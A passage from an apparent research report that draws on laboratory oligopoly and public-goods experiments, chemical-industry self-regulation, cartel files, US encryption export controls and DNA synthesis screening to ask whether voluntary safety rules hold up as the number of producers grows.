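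The results also fit poorly with the critical discount factor. After round 20, the computer continued the game each time with a probability of 5/6, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. In theory, that is high enough for four firms to sustain a high price but too low for eight. Yet four firms failed to do so without chat, and eight firms with chat kept the price above 50 on average. Agreeing on the same plan seems to have mattered more than whether firms could sustain it in theory.

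Six other four-firm markets could chat in the first half but not in the second. Their average price in the silent rounds was 67, compared with 6 in the four-firm markets that had not yet talked. Practice alone does not explain this, because groups that played both halves in silence averaged under 6 in the second half. So a period of open discussion among companies could have effects that last after it ends. But these groups never changed members, and a newcomer who had missed the discussion might not have felt bound by it.

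### Separating numbers from incentives

Adding a firm to any of these markets gives each participant one more person to coordinate with, watch and trust, which could produce a pure number effect. It also increases each firm's gain from cheating, which could produce an incentive effect. In the market used by Oechssler and colleagues, a firm that breaks a fully collusive agreement raises its profit for that round by about 13% if there are two firms and 56% if there are four. If an experiment finds less cooperation among four firms, the result alone doesn't show which effect is responsible.

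Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, designed a market in which the number of firms can change without changing the incentives. In the standard game, a firm's price depends on its rivals' total output, so each new rival adds to the pressure on that price. In their version, the price depends on the rivals' average output, so each unit produced by a rival lowered the firm's price by 3 in a two-firm market, 1.5 in a three-firm market and 1 in a four-firm market.

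Suppose every firm produces 10 units. The price starts at 81, and a firm's own output lowers it by 10. Its rivals' output lowers it by another 30 in total, whether there is one rival, two (15 each) or three (10 each), so the firm gets a price of 41. The number of firms also does not change the output that maximizes joint profit (10 units per firm), the output predicted without cooperation (16 per firm) or the reward for cheating. The critical discount factor therefore stays at about 0.61 for all three market sizes, whereas in the standard game it rises from 0.53 with two firms to 0.61 with four.

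At a French university, 360 participants each played one of the two versions for 20 rounds in fixed groups. The table gives average output divided by predicted output.

| Version | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 1.02 | not run | 1.30 |
| Incentives held constant | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The standard game reproduced the familiar pattern, with an estimated difference between two firms and four of 28% of predicted output. With constant incentives, the difference was only about 2%, and the margin of error makes a difference above 5% unlikely. The results for profits were similar.

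The labels on the choices mattered more than the number of firms. Hanaki and Masiliūnas worried that people would pick round numbers, so they relabelled outputs of 8 to 24 as 0 to 16 and reversed the scale for half the participants. Reversing the scale lowered output by about 9% of the predicted level, partly because many people liked choosing "10", which stood for a lower output on the reversed scale. The effect weakened in later rounds.

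Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that earlier experiments found less collusion in larger groups because incentives changed, or because the prominence of certain choices did, not because of the number of firms itself. If the same holds for safety rules, an agreement could survive many new members as long as each member still gained as much from keeping it and no more from breaking it.

Their two four-firm versions used the same profit formula, yet output was 30% above the prediction in one and equal to it in the other, so incentives to collude can't explain the gap. The versions differed in their labels and in the range of choices, which was 0 to 50 in the standard game and 8 to 24 in the new one. When the prediction is 16 and the range goes up to 50, a careless choice is more likely to be too high than too low. With two firms the standard prediction was about 27, near the middle of the range,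 so mistakes roughly cancelled out. Much of the apparent effect of size in the standard game may therefore have come from error rather than incentives.

Adding firms also had little cooperation to reduce, because even pairs produced, on average, almost exactly what theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate. Individual choices varied more. Participants chose a collusive output in 5.8 of the 20 rounds with two firms, 4.1 with three and 3.0 with four, but very high outputs were also common in pairs. Hanaki and Masiliūnas suggest that a single rival's output varies more than the average output of three rivals, so extreme responses are profitable more often. But some pairs may have managed to cooperate.

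An older experiment suggests that the number of firms matters even when the incentive to collude doesn't change. In 1968 Dolbear and colleagues ran price-setting markets in which, as Fonseca and Normann note, that incentive was constant by design. By Horstmann's figures, prices in the two-firm markets were 30% of the way from the predicted price to full collusion, while prices in the four-firm markets were slightly below the prediction. The sample was small, with 18 two-firm markets and nine four-firm markets, but the result makes it too early to conclude that numbers matter only through incentives.

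The result would also be hard to apply to weakest-link harm. Hanaki and Masiliūnas made profits depend on the average choice, which becomes steadier as a group grows. They point out that when payoffs depend on the lowest choice instead, a larger group is more likely to include a very low one. Holding incentives constant would not remove that risk.

### The same question with public goods

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had earlier used a different game to separate the effect of group size from that of individual incentives. Each participant divides tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account pays its owner 1 cent, while a token in the group account pays a smaller amount, such as 0.30 or 0.75 cents, to every member of the group, including those who contributed nothing. Each person earns most by contributing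 nothing, but everyone earns more if all contribute than if no one does. Companies face a similar choice when deciding whether to pay to protect a shared reputation.

If a contributed token is worth 3 cents to the whole group, each member receives 0.75 cents in a group of four and 0.30 cents in a group of ten. Isaac and Walker found that larger groups contributed a smaller share of their tokens when the return to each member fell as the group grew. When the return stayed the same, groups of ten contributed at least as much as groups of four.

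Critics replied that ten people are not a large group. In response, *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reported 87 more experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of up to 100. At a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more on average than groups of four and ten. At 0.75, size made no clear difference. Most of these students earned course credit instead of money, but three groups of 40 that played for cash contributed even more. By the last round, though, more than a third of the members of the 100-person groups were contributing nothing.

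These results are less reassuring than they look, because large groups had far more reason to cooperate. Keeping the return to each member constant meant making a token more valuable to the group as the group grew. At a return of 0.30, a token was worth 1.2 cents in total to a group of four and 30 cents to a group of 100. Full cooperation would have gained each member 10 cents a round in the small group and $14.50 in the large one, in the experiment's currency.

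Whether an industry resembles these large groups depends on whether newcomers reduce everyone else's benefit, as in the earlier example of a shared safety laboratory. Avoiding a scandal may be worth the same to each company no matter how many there are, but when companies divide a fixed pool of profit, each newcomer leaves less for the others. Most industries probably have both kinds of benefit.

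### From students to companies

Participants earned about €14 on average in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's experiment and about £14 in Fonseca and Normann's. Managers deciding whether to delay a product have much more at stake and must answer to shareholders and colleagues. One experiment in Horstmann's data used both students and managers. The students' markets became more competitive when a third firm joined, but the managers' markets hardly changed. This is a reason for caution about student results, but there were only 10 or 11 markets of managers at each size, too few to make the finding reliable.

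Most of the market experiments had two to four firms, and even Fonseca and Normann's had no more than eight. The public-goods experiments with groups of 100 are the better guide to large numbers of firms, but their participants did not compete for customers.

In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed each group before the first round, so a high price could not attract a newcomer and members had no reason to fear one. In a real industry, a rule could weaken as producers multiply even if the number of firms had no effect by itself, because each newcomer may take some of the profit that made the rule worth keeping.

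## Plant records from the chemical industry and files on exposed cartels

Since 1987 American plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers can check whether companies that joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme polluted less than those that stayed out.

### A code without penalties

King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, although those living within a few miles of a plant did. A Dow Chemical vice president quoted by Barnett and King said companies learned from the Bhopal disaster that even the best safety record would not protect them from another firm's accident.

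The trade association behind Responsible Care was the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council. The programme had ten principles, and six codes that listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should do but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

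Each company assessed its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the report, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study in 2000 it had expelled none. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied instead on embarrassment, since executives whose companies lagged had to face their peers at its meetings.

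### Emissions at members' plants

King and Lenox tested whether this gentle pressure worked, using records from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business that year. Otherwise, a synthetic fibre maker would look worse than an industrial gas maker however well it ran its plants.

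On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully report great progress. But only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

The evidence that membership slowed progress is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for all lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This stricter test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than outsiders, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

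A larger problem is that companies chose whether to join the programme. If companies that found pollution hardest to cut were the most likely to join, members would compare badly with outsiders even if the programme helped them. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this with data on 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying.

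The company's other plants were one source of such facts. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join but should not by itself change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method would fail if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, though statistical checks found no sign of this problem. For the full sample, which included companies with only one plant, the study used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

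Before the correction, members' plants appeared to emit over 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than similar plants outside the programme. The correction reduced the difference to about 5%, which was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so a useful benefit is unlikely. In some versions of the analysis, members' pollution was 7–9% higher, enough to cancel at least a year of the industry's normal progress. With a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the two economists later put the increase at about 15%. The estimates vary, but none shows that the programme reduced pollution on average.

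Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also estimated what would have happened if the 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had joined. Pollution per employee would have clearly risen at 377 of them and clearly fallen at only 17. If that is right, recruiting more members would have made pollution worse. The few plants where it would have fallen tended to be very dirty ones, which might have learned from cleaner members or come under more pressure from them.

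Pollution may be the wrong measure for judging a programme that began after an accident. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran applied a similar method to accidents at 2,963 plants in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). Li, Khanna and Vidovic list that study in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* among those that found self-regulation can improve members' performance. A better record on accidents would make sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

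### Joining for cover

Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts the members its organisers least want, because those members gain most from joining and nobody can screen them out. King and Lenox found signs of it in Responsible Care. Members tended to pollute more than other companies in the same line of business, and to work in dirtier lines of business. They also tended to be large and well known. King and Lenox measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. The programme therefore seems to have attracted both companies with a valuable reputation to protect and companies that needed to shield themselves from criticism over pollution.

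Suppose nobody checks what members do, and membership costs £500,000 a year in fees and paperwork. A clean company gains £1 million a year from belonging, while a dirty one gains £5 million because it is more likely to need a defence in court. Both join. If the cost rises to £1.5 million, only the clean company leaves.

Suppose the cost stays at £500,000 but members must prove they have cut their emissions. If this costs the clean company almost nothing and the dirty one £6 million, the dirty company stays out. Membership then becomes a reliable sign of good conduct, but the dirty plant keeps running. Strict checks can therefore improve a programme's membership without reducing weakest-link harm, unless customers or regulators also penalise companies that stay out.

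Adverse selection can also destroy a scheme over time, as clean companies leave to avoid being associated with dirty ones. King and Lenox looked for this but did not find it. Companies that joined or left after 1990 resembled existing members, so the programme seems to have had a mixed membership from the start.

### Why the programme survived

Responsible Care did soften the share-price losses that companies suffered after other firms' accidents, and Barnett and King traced this improvement to cases where the accident happened at a member company. They suggest that members had reassured the public by being more open. Plants gave thousands of tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager reported no longer having the same fears about it. Barnett and King did not measure this outreach directly, so their explanation is plausible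 but unproven.

The programme could therefore protect the industry's reputation even if it did nothing about pollution. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with a fishery, where overfishing directly hurts the people who fish. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation, so a trade association can help its members by changing what the public thinks.

Outsiders shared this benefit without joining, which raises the question of why members stayed. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) used ten years of chemical industry data to compare two explanations: members received something that outsiders did not, or they stayed to keep alive a programme that helped the whole industry. The data fitted the second explanation. The free riders tended to be small firms or firms that made few chemicals, and Lenox suspects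 that their absence from the programme mattered little to the public. Members may also have put pressure on one another, since chemical companies are among each other's biggest customers, but Barnett and King found only anecdotes about this.

A programme can last for decades without changing its members' conduct, so its age is poor evidence that it works.

### Outside audits

The association began to tighten the programme around the time researchers criticised it. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Outside certification of Responsible Care itself became compulsory in 2005. The programme also got new leaders, who reportedly disciplined some members. Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business,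 thought the changes had helped.

Later studies have not confirmed this. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with outsiders before and after certification became compulsory. They found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li and colleagues, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

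One possible explanation is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without checking whether pollution has fallen. Another is that audits matter only if failing one has serious consequences. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders, and pointed to the nuclear operators' programme, which a government regulator backed. Certification brought outside auditors into Responsible Care, but a company that disliked the result could still leave the association and keep making chemicals.

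### What the chemical record can show about numbers

Responsible Care is mainly a test of self-regulation without sanctions. It provides much less evidence about what happens when the number of producers grows, because no surge of new producers strained it. King and Lenox counted 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* puts the number at more than 150 in 2023. None of these studies compared the same programme in an industry of ten companies and an industry of a thousand.

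In the plant data, participation was slightly more common where there were fewer large producers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured concentration in each line of business with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Ten equal companies would score 1,000. The average was 730 for members' plants and 643 for other plants, equivalent to about 14 and 16 equal companies. This is only a hint that the number of producers mattered, because members also differed from outsiders in many other ways.

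The second hint is that half of the plants outside the programme belonged to companies with only one plant, compared with 3% of the plants inside it. If cheaper entry mostly brings in small companies, this pattern suggests that few of them will join and that the share of producers following the rules will fall. The share of output produced under the rules would fall less.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries, nearly all firms usually adopt a programme at the same time. This suggests that small groups can more easily get everyone to join, but it leaves researchers without a comparison group. Statisticians can therefore best measure the programmes that have many free riders.

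### How many companies exposed cartels had

Cartels offer more direct evidence on numbers because an investigator's file usually lists the participating companies. Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, examined 41 cartels that the European Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The median cartel had five members, the average was six, and about 85% had fewer than ten. Four earlier studies found somewhat larger cartels, typically with six to ten members, though a few very large cartels raised the average in one study to 29. Davies and Olczak excluded cases involving associations of firms, which may have removed some of the largest groups.

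These cartels had more members than the groups that usually manage to cooperate without talking. In laboratory markets, silent cooperation is uncommon with more than two firms. Davies and Olczak found that the European Commission, in its merger rulings, expected companies to coordinate silently almost exclusively where two firms of similar size would dominate the market. Those rulings record officials' predictions rather than observed behaviour, but only five of the 41 cartels had that structure, and many had members of very unequal size.

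The most likely explanation is that cartel members can talk. They can agree on a price, divide up customers and settle disputes, as the experiments with typed chat suggest. Companies writing a safety rule can usually talk too, and openly, so the cartel figures are probably a better guide to their behavior than the figures for cooperation without talking.

However, the files cover only cartels that were caught, which could bias the numbers in either direction. A large cartel has more people who might confess. If each member has a 5% chance of exposing the cartel in a given year, a cartel of three has a 14% chance of exposure that year and a cartel of ten has a 40% chance. If both sizes were equally common, investigators would catch nearly three times as many of the larger ones in the first year. Two companies may also be able to keep prices high without an agreement, in which case there is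 nothing to prosecute. Both effects would make the typical cartel in the files larger than the typical group that colludes.

Other problems make it hard to tell how the number of companies affects a cartel's success. The files omit groups that tried to form a cartel and failed, and large groups may fail more often. They also don't show how many industries of each size never had a cartel. If five-company industries are common, many cartels would have five members even if five companies were no easier to organise than ten. Davies and Olczak add that cartels may themselves increase the number of companies, since their high prices can keep weak ones in business.

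Even if the average of six members is accurate, it can't simply be applied to safety rules, because a cartel can profit from raising prices while a few outsiders keep selling. Davies and Olczak found that the median cartel controlled about 90% of its market, and seven of the 41 controlled less than 70%. A rule against weakest-link harm, which a single producer can cause, needs every capable producer to comply.

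## Counts of encryption products under US export controls

The US restrictions on exporting encryption were law rather than self-regulation, and they applied to only some of the capable producers. In 1999 and again in 2016, researchers counted the foreign products that the restrictions did not cover. Between tightening and loosening the law, the government also tried to persuade companies to accept a voluntary rule.

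### A munition with a 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption were governments and armed forces, and the United States put it on its munitions list. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named both the product and the buyer. Diffie and Landau (2000) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that this worked badly for ordinary commerce, because approval could take months and companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who the buyer was.

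In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to faster approval for software with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is a string of bits (binary digits), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 56-bit key therefore takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

Keys of 40 bits soon proved too short to be secure. In 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. By January 1997 finding a 40-bit key took three and a half hours. At that speed, a 56-bit key would still have taken about 26 years. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was probably a political compromise.

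No law limited encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened it there too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and producing two versions of a product was expensive, so companies had little reason to build a stronger one for the home market.

### The key recovery bargain

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which two government agencies would each hold part of a spare key. Companies objected to the government holding keys, and few bought the chip. In October 1996 the administration tried again with "key recovery", in which the customer or an outside agent would keep the spare key and give it to the police when the law required.

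This time the government offered something in return. According to *Encryption Technology*, the Congressional Research Service's history of the dispute, companies could export products with key recovery at any key length after one review. A company that promised to develop such products could also export 56-bit encryption without key recovery for two years, while the government checked its progress every six months. After that, as the privacy group EPIC pointed out, the government would bar exports of systems without key recovery.

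The next day, eleven organisations formed a Key Recovery Alliance: Apple, Atalla, Digital Equipment, Groupe Bull, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, NCR, RSA, Sun, Trusted Information Systems and the parcel company UPS (Business Wire, *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption*, 1996). RSA's president said that "export controls are a fact of life". In December, Young forwarded an announcement that the alliance had grown to 40 members, including America Online, Motorola and McAfee (*KRA_gak*, 1996). Microsoft and Netscape, which made the leading web browsers, had not joined.

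The alliance's published aims were loose. Members would set up committees, study the options and ensure that products with key recovery could work with those without it. They did not promise to stop selling products without key recovery, so joining required little of a company and left it free to choose what to sell.

McAfee's membership lasted about a year. In December 1997 McAfee's successor, Network Associates, bought the company behind Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a strong email encryption program with no spare key. Network Associates then left the alliance, citing the purchase, according to the statement copied in *NA/McAfee pulls out of KRAP* (1997). In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had written its own version of PGP from a printed book, which anyone could legally export. That same month more than 100 companies and organisations, including some alliance members, formed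 Americans for Computer Privacy to lobby against the export controls and mandatory key recovery.

The bargain failed mainly because customers didn't want the key recovery it required. Businesses liked having spare keys to stored files, in case an employee lost the original, but had much less use for spare keys to messages in transit. Cryptographers warned that every spare key gave thieves another way in. Foreign governments and suppliers told local buyers that all American encryption had a back door. Other countries didn't make key recovery compulsory either, and several that had moved toward doing so, including France, reversed course.

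The permission to export 56-bit products, which the government had offered in return for a promise of key recovery, also lost value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that it could break a 56-bit key with less than $250,000 of equipment. Two months later the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. The commerce secretary had already said that the policy was right but its implementation was a failure.

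The number of members explains little of this. An alliance of three companies would have faced the same reluctant customers, who could still have bought from producers outside it.

### The 1999 count

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted foreign encryption products in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They started from a database that Trusted Information Systems had kept since 1993, then posted requests for information to mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. After three weeks they had added 149 products, for a total of 805 from 35 countries outside the United States. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

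The database listed about 450 foreign products by mid-1995 and 656, from 29 countries, in December 1997. Some of this growth probably reflects better searching, since a list that researchers keep adding to will grow even if the market doesn't. From 1997 to 1999, the number of foreign companies rose 8%, from 474 to 512, while the number of products rose 23%. Both company counts include distributors that didn't make any products themselves.

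At least 167 of the 805 products used algorithms that Hoffman and colleagues classed as strong, with keys generally of 112 bits or more. Many of the others used 56-bit keys, which were still longer than the 40-bit export limit that had applied until 1996. Because a criminal needs only one strong product, keeping strong encryption from a particular criminal is about as hard with 167 alternatives as with 805.

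Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average, based on products they had bought or downloaded over the years, but they gave no test scores. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* held that American encryption was better on the whole, and it also published no tests. Both sides had an interest in the answer. The Bureau ran the export controls, while Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of Hoffman and colleagues' survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for Network Associates.

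The survey's examples of companies that profited from the controls may be its most useful evidence. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. An Estonian company, Cybernetica, advertised "no backdoors", and a British one called American exports "crippled". The controls restricted the leading producers, which gave newcomers a reason to enter the market and helped increase the number of producers outside the controls' reach.

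### The 2016 count

The question came up again when police in several countries complained that they could not read encrypted phones and messages, and governments discussed requiring back doors. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). They asked readers of Schneier's security blog for suggestions, checked lists on Wikipedia and elsewhere, and searched app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub.

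The released version, dated 11 February 2016, lists 865 products from 55 countries, including the United States. Of these, 304 were American, 546 were foreign, and 15 had no identifiable home country. Some accounts give a higher foreign total because *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016), the blog post announcing the results, opened with a figure of 567. The detailed list in the same post gives 546, which matches the report and is the better figure. Schneier promised a corrected version within weeks, but people normally cite version 1.0.

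The fall from 805 foreign products to 546 doesn't mean foreign encryption became harder to get. Both teams described their totals as minimums, and very few products appear on both lists. Schneier and colleagues suggest that the internet reduced the number because one program could serve the whole world, whereas many products in 1999 were available only by post. By 2016, 44% of the foreign products were free.

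Schneier and colleagues found no difference in quality between American and foreign products, but they relied largely on marketing material. They also had trouble deciding where some products came from. For example, they listed OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as Australian. A member of the project replied on the blog that only one of its 15 active developers lived in Australia, and that there were hundreds of complete copies of the code around the world. Companies can also move. Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. A count by country therefore understates how hard such producers are to control.

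### How the controls came down

PGP showed how easy it had become to produce encryption software. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote it in the early 1990s by combining well-known methods, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. After copies spread abroad, a federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann for more than a year but brought no charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government didn't try to stop publication.

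That left the government defending an odd distinction between code on paper and code on disk. Philip Karn, an engineer, applied to export a disk containing code that had already appeared in a book. The State Department refused, and Karn lost in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program online, won at first. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the Constitution, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, which never took place.

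At the end of 1996, the US government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to private customers after a technical review, except to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. They could also sell ordinary retail products to governments, and source code that anyone could use freely became largely exempt. Later that year, after the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, the United States removed the waiting period for exports to those countries.

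The controls still exist in 2026 but are much weaker. Encryption remains on the Commerce Department's list, and some products still require a review or a report. Most commercial products need no individual licence. In 2021 the department stopped requiring people to notify it when they publish source code that uses standard encryption methods.

### Foreign supply or politics

Judging by the timing, the availability of 805 foreign products was probably not why the government gave up the controls. It had known about hundreds of foreign products since at least 1995. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered that the controls apply even where comparable foreign products existed, and they stayed in force for three more years. Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, called the controls "futile" because buyers could easily get strong encryption overseas.

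Pressure at home changed more between 1996 and 1999. A bill to relax the controls gained 257 co-sponsors, a majority of the House, and five committees had approved versions of it by July 1999. Two of those versions would have strengthened the president's powers over exports, so the bill's success was not certain. Diffie and Landau nevertheless describe the administration's announcement that September as a capitulation to avoid losing control to Congress. They add that Vice President Gore, who made the announcement, needed Silicon Valley's support in the coming presidential election.

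Their longer list of causes begins with the internet, which created demand for encryption that politicians couldn't ignore. It also includes freely shared source code, the Bernstein case, disagreement with Europe and the armed forces' wish to buy ordinary commercial software with good security. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* gives more credit to a long campaign by companies, privacy groups and technologists.

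Foreign supply still mattered, because it gave the lobbyists their best argument. Without rivals such as Brokat, American companies could have complained about weak products but not about losing customers to stronger ones. Most plausibly, foreign producers made the controls expensive, and the people who bore the cost then used Congress and the courts to remove them. The surveys measured only supply, so they can't show how much each contributed.

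### The case that delay was worth having

The government could reply that it had never expected to stop encryption for good. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less.

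The committee found that the controls had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". American companies accounted for more than half of the world's sales of information technology. Very few foreign companies sold general software with encryption built in, and a government study released in 1996 found none that did. Many of the hundreds of foreign encryption products were therefore poor substitutes for a word processor or email program that encrypted everything automatically. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, concluded that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years.

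The size of the delay is uncertain. The committee noted that few people used encryption in the United States either, where it was legal, so lack of interest probably explains part of the slow spread abroad. But the comparison is imperfect, because the export rules had also discouraged companies from selling strong encryption at home.

Restraining only the biggest suppliers still helped intelligence agencies, which scanned huge numbers of messages. Their equipment had a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and each unencrypted message made that easier, so the harm from encryption added up across users. Against a careful terrorist or a major foreign power, the controls faced the weakest-link problem, because one foreign seller or one download was enough to provide encryption. The committee also noted that major powers already made their own.

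The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) used the same point about large suppliers to argue that controls could still be very effective, since a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The equivalent voluntary safety rule would be an agreement among the leading companies that holds for a few years before newcomers catch up. Such an agreement could be valuable if someone used the time to prepare, for example by building defences against the product's misuse.

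The delay also left ordinary users with keys that a hobbyist could break. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, forecast that keeping the policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, but the government relaxed the controls before anyone could test the forecast. The intelligence gained in those years is mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it justified the delay.

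## Market shares and test orders in synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order wrote their own safety rules, and the number of these companies has roughly quadrupled since 2010. Their record therefore comes closer to a direct test of what happens to voluntary rules as producers multiply than the record of American software companies, which exported weak encryption because the law made them.

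### What the companies sell and what they check

DNA stores information as a sequence of four chemical units, usually written A, C, G and T. A customer, typically a university or drug company laboratory, enters a sequence on a supplier's website and receives the DNA by post. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short strands can arrive within 24 hours, while gene-length DNA takes about a week. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and study how cells work.

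Some sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins, so a supplier could unknowingly help someone make a weapon. Suppliers try to prevent this by screening sequences and customers. Software compares each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and a trained person reviews any close match, because harmless and dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes. The company also checks who the buyer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

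*Double-Edged DNA* (Tucker 2010) describes screening at Blue Heron Biotechnology, an American company that began checking orders after the anthrax letters of 2001. Its software flagged many sequences, but its reviewers never found a customer with bad intentions. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which scientists had discovered the year before. Blue Heron checked the order, judged it legitimate and filled it.

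Misuse of synthetic DNA is a weakest-link harm because a buyer needs only one willing supplier. So far, though, nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a plan by staff of the biosecurity charity Sentinel Bio.

### The contest of 2009

The first attempt at a common rule did not last. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox virus DNA, chosen with scientists' advice to be as harmless as possible, and reported that many suppliers did not always screen orders. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis, which worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). But the consortium relied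 on volunteers and eventually became inactive. It had only seven founding members, so it is unlikely to have failed because it was too large.

In April 2007 five German companies formed a second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), which circulated a draft code of conduct in 2008. Under the code, software would compare each order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, and an expert would assess the closest match. If the match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before making the DNA. Many suppliers already did this, but the experts' time was expensive.

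In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers of synthetic genes, DNA2.0 in California and Geneart in Germany, proposed a cheaper way to screen orders. Software would check each order against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, and no expert would review the results. Critics objected that this was weaker than the screening many companies already did, and by September the two companies had backed down.

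The IASB finished its code that November at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that the association's five members had pledged to adopt it, while other companies were still considering it. Blue Heron's chief scientist, John Mulligan, told Lok that "it is hard to get competing companies to agree on anything". Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon joined the five. Blue Heron and Geneart declined because the code left technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies.

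Two weeks later, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, Geneart, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and their own protocol. In IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five promised to screen the complete sequence of every gene order, check every customer and keep records for at least eight years. The protocol also required an expert to review any match with a pathogen. A few months earlier, DNA2.0 and Geneart had proposed dropping human review.

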